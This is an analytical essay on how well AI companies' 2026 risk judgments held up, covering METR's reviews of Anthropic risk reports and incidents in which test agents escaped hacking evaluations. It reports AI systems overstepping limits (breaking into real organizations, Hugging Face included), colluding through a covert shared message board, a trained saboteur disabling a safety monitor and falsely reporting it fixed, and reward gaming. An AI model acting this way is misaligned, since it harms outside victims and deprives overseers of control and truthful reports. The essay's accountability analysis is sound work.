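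METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk, and said it "would likely disagree" with that rating based on the report alone. It agreed with the rating anyway because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. That absence is stronger evidence about fields where many outsiders used the model than about work inside Anthropic, which outsiders rarely see.

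METR's agreement in May is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic decided in February, when it had to judge the model without evidence from three months of public use. The judgment was probably right, but Anthropic did not yet have good published grounds for it.

Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same verdict, because correcting a miscounted reply could not supply the missing evidence. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

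### Predicted and measured speed

METR had reason from its own research to distrust what people say about working with AI. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

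Those tools are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR believed the real gain was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR set out to redesign it.

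The slowdown measured in 2025 does not show how the models of late 2026 affect people's speed. The more lasting result is that skilled people misjudged whether a tool helped or hindered them, even after finishing the work.

The implications for Anthropic's survey are less clear. If staff overrate AI's help, as the programmers did, a unanimous "no" is more reassuring than it looks, because even people inclined to overrate the model didn't think it could replace a colleague. But staff may also have known that a "yes" could bring costly safeguards or delays. They were also forecasting what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, which is harder than estimating how long finished work took. METR's objection doesn't depend on the direction of the error, because answers with an unknown bias can't support a confident rating either way.

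### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its next full risk report, which raised the misalignment rating from very low to low. METR reviewed two sections of the report within about two weeks of each other and had very different access for each review.

One of the eight main claims in the section on misalignment is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered. Anthropic gave four reasons, two of which, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the claim depends on how independent the reasons are. For example, if the training process taught a model to behave well in tests, both the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models might be misleading. Anthropic lists as one of the section's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. METR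 had raised this concern in both of its sabotage reviews, though Anthropic's staff may have reached the same view on their own.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes without altering their conclusions. A review like this can catch a bad inference but is unlikely to discover a fact the drafters left out. It should count for less than the October 2025 review, in which METR could question the company and then challenge its answers.

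For the November review, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including performance figures for unreleased models. Besides checking Anthropic's argument, it tried to measure how much the company's research had sped up.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

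This is a clear example of uncertainty absorption. The drafters knew that the estimate straddled a line, but readers of the public sentence learned only which side it fell on. The line matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at about this point. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the reason.

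METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, before the danger is high.

### How solid the factor of two is

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the fuller argument, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

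The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the increase look larger. The company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace, so a doubling from a slow period would not necessarily meet it.

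METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this figure was subjective, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with one another.

Staff also rated their own speed in informal polls, by reacting with emoji to messages in the company's chat system. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even after the 2025 trial, the gap between 12 and the measured figure of about two doesn't by itself show that the staff were wrong, because the two figures describe different things. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in a personal capacity that both could be roughly right.

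Her reasoning starts from the two sources of progress in AI, which are more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. Suppose methods originally contributed half of the progress. For the total to double, the contribution from methods must triple:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so if computing power stays fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work done. Tripling progress would then take nine times as much work. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to around ten times.

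The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps require methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers to do about 3.2 times as much work, before allowing for harder discoveries. The staff's answer of 12 would then probably be a large overestimate. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI help was worth even as much as having every employee work at four times normal speed. The polls therefore can't confirm the factor of two, because they look believable only if a reader already assumes something close to it.

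Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of them matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. In the same week, the company said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it has already met the threshold, while her colleagues call this "plausible".

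### Why the reviews differ

The best comparison in the series is between METR's reviews of March and May 2026. Both examined February reports on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had approved. METR accepted both ratings, but it found the argument about sabotage weak only in places and the argument about automated research inadequate. Any pressure from Anthropic's leadership or its commercial interest in the model presumably applied to both reports, so organizational placement alone doesn't explain the difference.

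A simpler explanation is that one question had better tests than the other. For sabotage, Anthropic could observe the model's behavior, read its reasoning, and plant hidden faults to see whether auditors found them. For automated research, the model had become too capable for the tests to measure, so the company relied on opinion instead. This explanation also fits what happened in November, when METR had far better data but still could not give an answer much more precise than "somewhere around two".

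Different people may also have written the two arguments. Anthropic named four authors for the main report in 2025, but a company-wide risk report draws on specialists in several fields. The people at METR probably changed as well. Either organization's good and bad judgments may therefore have come from different people, and no published record compares the same authors on both questions.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is harder to rule out as an influence. Money seems less of a concern, since METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026) and by August 2026 had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But a reviewer who wanted to keep its access might accept the company's headline rating and criticize only the supporting argument, which is roughly what METR did in March and May. An honest reviewer would do the same if the risk really was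 very low and the arguments for it were poor.

Some details count against excessive deference. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, and in November it questioned a public statement about a threshold with real consequences for the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. However, that finding was not entirely unwelcome at Anthropic, whose chief executive had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

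Agreement between METR and Anthropic does not prove that either is right, because much of what METR knows comes from Anthropic. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview only one employee to check the company's other answers.

One of those other answers concerned whether training had penalized Opus 4 for what it wrote in its reasoning, which might have taught it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first reply, the two organizations would have agreed on a premise that may have been false, and a reader could not have discovered this by comparing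 their conclusions.

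## AI companies' risk judgments compared with later events

Nobody can yet check the ratings METR reviewed against outcomes, because the catastrophes they concern have not happened. But AI companies also make smaller judgments, for example that an audit works, that a safeguard is running or that a test is safe to continue. In 2026, later events or fuller evidence tested several of these within weeks or months.

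| Date in 2026 | Judgment | Known at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Anthropic: its audit can catch a model that openly sabotages the company | The auditor had classified all five test models correctly | Audits gave no warning of severe misconduct in hacking tests |
| February | Anthropic: the risk of sabotage by its models is very low but not negligible | Nobody had noticed a break-in by an early Opus 4.6 in January | No known catastrophe, but a similar category rose to low in August |
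| February | Anthropic: the risk from known weapons is very low but not negligible | The drafters had not considered the platforms without filters | Anthropic changed this rating to low in August |
| April | Anthropic: Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a leap that calls for restricted access | The company's own tests | In June, Epoch AI confirmed part of the leap |
| April | Anthropic: Mythos Preview's misaligned acts do not imply significantly more risk | Reckless acts on hard tasks, and rare concealment by earlier versions | A later model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public site |
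| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff: a hacking test need not stop | Agents were passing messages through a shared server and using it to move through the network | On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the server |
| July 7 | OpenAI: hacking tests can resume | Staff had blocked the security holes they knew about | Agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face from July 11 |
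| July 30 | Anthropic: three break-ins were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures | A week's study, mainly of what the models had written | On September 9, Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned and disclosed a fourth break-in |
| August 14 | Anthropic: the risk from misalignment is low, up from very low | The July account of three break-ins | The revised diagnosis in September, and no known catastrophe |

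Some of these outcomes are events, such as a break-in, but others are the same company's later judgments, which are weaker evidence that its first judgments were wrong.

### What the January audit could catch

Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs by training a Claude model on examples of sabotage. One learned from openly destructive examples and the other two from subtler ones. When told in a test to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the most destructive model disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported the problem fixed. The harmless models were more erratic than the Claude models the public uses, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. However, the saboteurs were easier to catch because they also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

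The sample is also small, with three saboteurs caught out of three. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in 20.

In the same year, Claude models attacked real organizations during hacking tests that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic wrote in September that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

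Anthropic had reported milder signs. Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials it should not have been looking for, and another model, Claude Fable 5, had fixed prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But the company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

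Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs found six with break-ins. A random sample of 2,100 of those runs, about as many transcripts as the January audit generated, would have had only a 9% chance of including a break-in. But when Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The break-ins were apparently rare because the opportunity seldom arose, so a few tests that created that opportunity might have exposed the problem. However, Anthropic designed the simulation after it knew what to look for.

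Anthropic's own staff ran both the successful test and the audits that produced no warning, so the evaluators' place in the organization can't by itself explain the different results. The documented cause is the audits' scope, which didn't include the relevant situation. No public evidence suggests that a manager kept it out, and testing it may not have occurred to anyone.

### From a faulty test setup to misaligned conduct

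Anthropic began searching its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had identified three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. The evidence was easy to find, so the difficulty of the question does not explain why Anthropic had not found the break-ins sooner.

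An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic says a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open without either knowing. The division of work between them is therefore a documented cause of the break-ins. Calling this structural secrecy would be a stronger claim, because that requires someone to have known. On August 31, Anthropic added that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterward.

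The July 30 account called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The instructions told the models they were offline, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

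Forty-one days later, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The facts of the three break-ins had hardly changed, but Anthropic was using different methods. The July account relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. For the September assessment, staff restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. When staff made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model usually kept attacking when staff reran it, so its decision to stop in the original test may have been luck.

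Anthropic already had a reason to distrust the models' written reasoning. By April, it had found that some training runs had accidentally let this reasoning affect the models' rewards, which can teach a model to write what a grader will reward. The August risk report, as quoted by Zvi, estimated that this had happened in 2.7% of training episodes for Mythos 5. The published accounts do not state whether anyone considered this when writing the July account.

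The first search also missed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, because the AI agents looking for relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which models had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, before METR's outside review began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as severe.

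According to Anthropic, its wish to disclose the incidents quickly limited its July search and analysis, so a self-imposed deadline was one cause of the errors. The company may also have preferred a comfortable answer, since blaming the setup reflects better on its product than blaming the model, and its July account ended with several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

But Anthropic also disclosed in that account that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. A company trying to protect its model would probably have left this out, and would not have reversed its own diagnosis six weeks later. The emphasis on the setup was also partly right. Anthropic still believes the break-ins would not have happened if the connection had been closed.

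### Eleven months without weapons filters

The February weapons rating failed because the filters were off on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The Next Web explains that this happened because traffic there carried a marker meant only for internal use. Contractors exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models while the filters were off.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance to do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

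That possibility weakens the later check for misuse, which found nothing clearly concerning. Of the 1,197 conversations that a model flagged as high risk, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read only the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the red-teaming group. Even if none of those 30 was a problem, as many as 34 of the 378 could be. Most of the 378 were presumably real red-teaming, but any conversations from a malicious contractor in a red-teaming job would also be in this group.

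Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it still raised the February rating and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This reasoning is sound because one unnoticed failure is evidence about how well the company notices failures in general.

The scope of the February assessment is a documented cause of the error. Structural secrecy may also have contributed, but nothing published suggests that an approver removed a warning.

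### The August ratings

The August report covered events up to July 15, but Anthropic also considered the break-ins it discovered later that month when it raised the misalignment rating. Another passage Zvi quotes rates the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as "low". Zvi argues that this alone rules out an overall rating of "very low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. His objection holds if the overall rating includes deliberate misalignment, but Anthropic treats that risk separately from accidental misalignment.

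Of the four ratings, the one for novel weapons did not change from February, but the one for automated research is harder to compare. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it "stays at" low, but the original February report rated that risk very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise that section after its review in May, which may explain the discrepancy. Anyone scoring a company's judgments therefore needs to keep the first published version.

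Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check the August draft against internal documents and messages, which took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model called the misalignment section largely faithful but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. Mythos 5 was an odd choice of reviewer because its own conduct was among the evidence, but Anthropic published its criticisms and called them fair.

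Senior people disagreed about raising the misalignment rating, so the approval chain may have affected the result. If it did, it pushed toward caution. The public does not know who proposed the increase or who resisted it. A deadline also affected the text. Anthropic says that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of the model's criticisms in more detail.

### Who knew what at OpenAI

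OpenAI's case is the clearest evidence of a warning that failed to reach the right people. In May, agents that were supposed to work alone during training began leaving messages for one another on a shared software server. Some also found ways onto the internet. In July, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

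The table follows OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action |
| June 27 | Security responders and on-call staff | An alert came from a hacking test whose agents were using the server for messages and to move through the network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
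| July 5–6 | Incident responders | Someone had gained full control of the server | Took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the known security holes |
| July 5–6 | Leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents | The server was compromised, but not that agents had built a message board or why it mattered | Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Security staff | A new alert, which they connected to the Hugging Face intrusion | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

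The team that saw the messages in May and the staff who investigated on June 27 both had information that had not reached the leaders when they dealt with the server in July. To the leaders, the July problem therefore looked like a security hole to repair. If they had had the information, they might have realized that the agents were sharing methods of attack and would probably look for another way to do so. OpenAI reports that agents had rebuilt a message board by July 8, the day after testing resumed.

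Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The inquiry is more consistent with OpenAI not knowing that its agents were responsible than with OpenAI hiding it, because it invited questions from the company most likely to trace the attack.

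OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of these warning signs. This criticism is stronger for the later signs. Hacking tests are supposed to produce behavior that looks like hacking, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. In May, a few odd messages could reasonably have seemed minor. By June 27, responders knew that agents were using the server to move through OpenAI's network, so the problem was much easier to recognize at the time.

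The documented cause is that communication broke down between the people who had seen the warning signs and the leaders responsible for the response. Theorists describe warnings being lost between layers in much the same way. OpenAI's remedies include a more centralized process for handling incidents, which suggests that it reached a similar diagnosis. The burden of proof may also have contributed, because on-call staff considered whether they had to stop the test, so it continued unless someone made the case against it. The launch schedule or a manager's preference could also have influenced that decision, but OpenAI has not published evidence that either did.

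OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent investigation, but only of events from July 7 to 13. This period includes the intrusion but not the May observation, the June 27 decision or the response to the compromised server. OpenAI described the missed warnings in its own report, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but the investigation's limited scope left the public without an independent assessment of those warnings. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

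### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

Anthropic made the more alarming judgment in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. In April, it judged that the model's hacking ability had jumped too far for a general release. It instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, but an older model given the same time and access might also have found thousands.

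Anthropic's judgment about exploiting flaws therefore holds up well, but its judgment about finding them remains uncertain. Epoch AI saw only public evidence, so its doubts do not show that Anthropic's private evidence was weak. Anthropic had commercial reasons to exaggerate the danger, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but it also gave up revenue by restricting access. Nobody has documented that either motive affected its judgment.

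The later break-ins do not confirm the April judgment of the model's ability, because they revealed more about how models would behave than about their skill. Anthropic says that the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex security flaws.

Anthropic's April judgment looks weaker on willingness. Anthropic had observed that Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not believe this implied a significantly elevated risk of serious harm. It later wrote that the break-ins had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known failings could be. The company had noticed the trait but underestimated its possible consequences. The break-ins do not fully refute the April judgment, because other models committed them and none caused a catastrophe. Anthropic had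 also rated the risk higher than for earlier models and warned that it would need to improve its safeguards faster.

### Similar mistakes in different companies

OpenAI's agents attacked flaws in a test environment the company ran itself, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open at an outside firm. The two companies also have different reporting lines and approval rules. Yet both relied too heavily on the test environment to contain their models, and Meta later disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. Similar errors at several companies suggest that they happened partly because the whole field had underestimated a new danger. Competitive pressure could also produce similar errors, since all three companies face it.

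People at both Anthropic and OpenAI also dismissed valid warnings from automated monitors. OpenAI did so in its June 27 decision. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes treated flagged training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During a monthlong freeze on changes, it then found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in its main collection. Reviewers who have too many flags to check can make this mistake even if nobody wants a reassuring answer.

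Anthropic did catch another training problem early. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had caused the problem. Few people would have heard of this if the summer's failures had not prompted the company to explain its safety work.

Counting published failures is a poor way to compare AI companies. Anthropic knows of four break-ins because it reviewed its old test transcripts, and a company that never did so might report none. Legal risk also gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully. In the week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios.

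The explanation of Anthropic's case may depend on whether anyone there or at Irregular noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic about this in August, and wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's reply had not addressed the question. If nobody noticed anything, the delay was a failure of monitoring, but if someone did, the case would look much more like OpenAI's.
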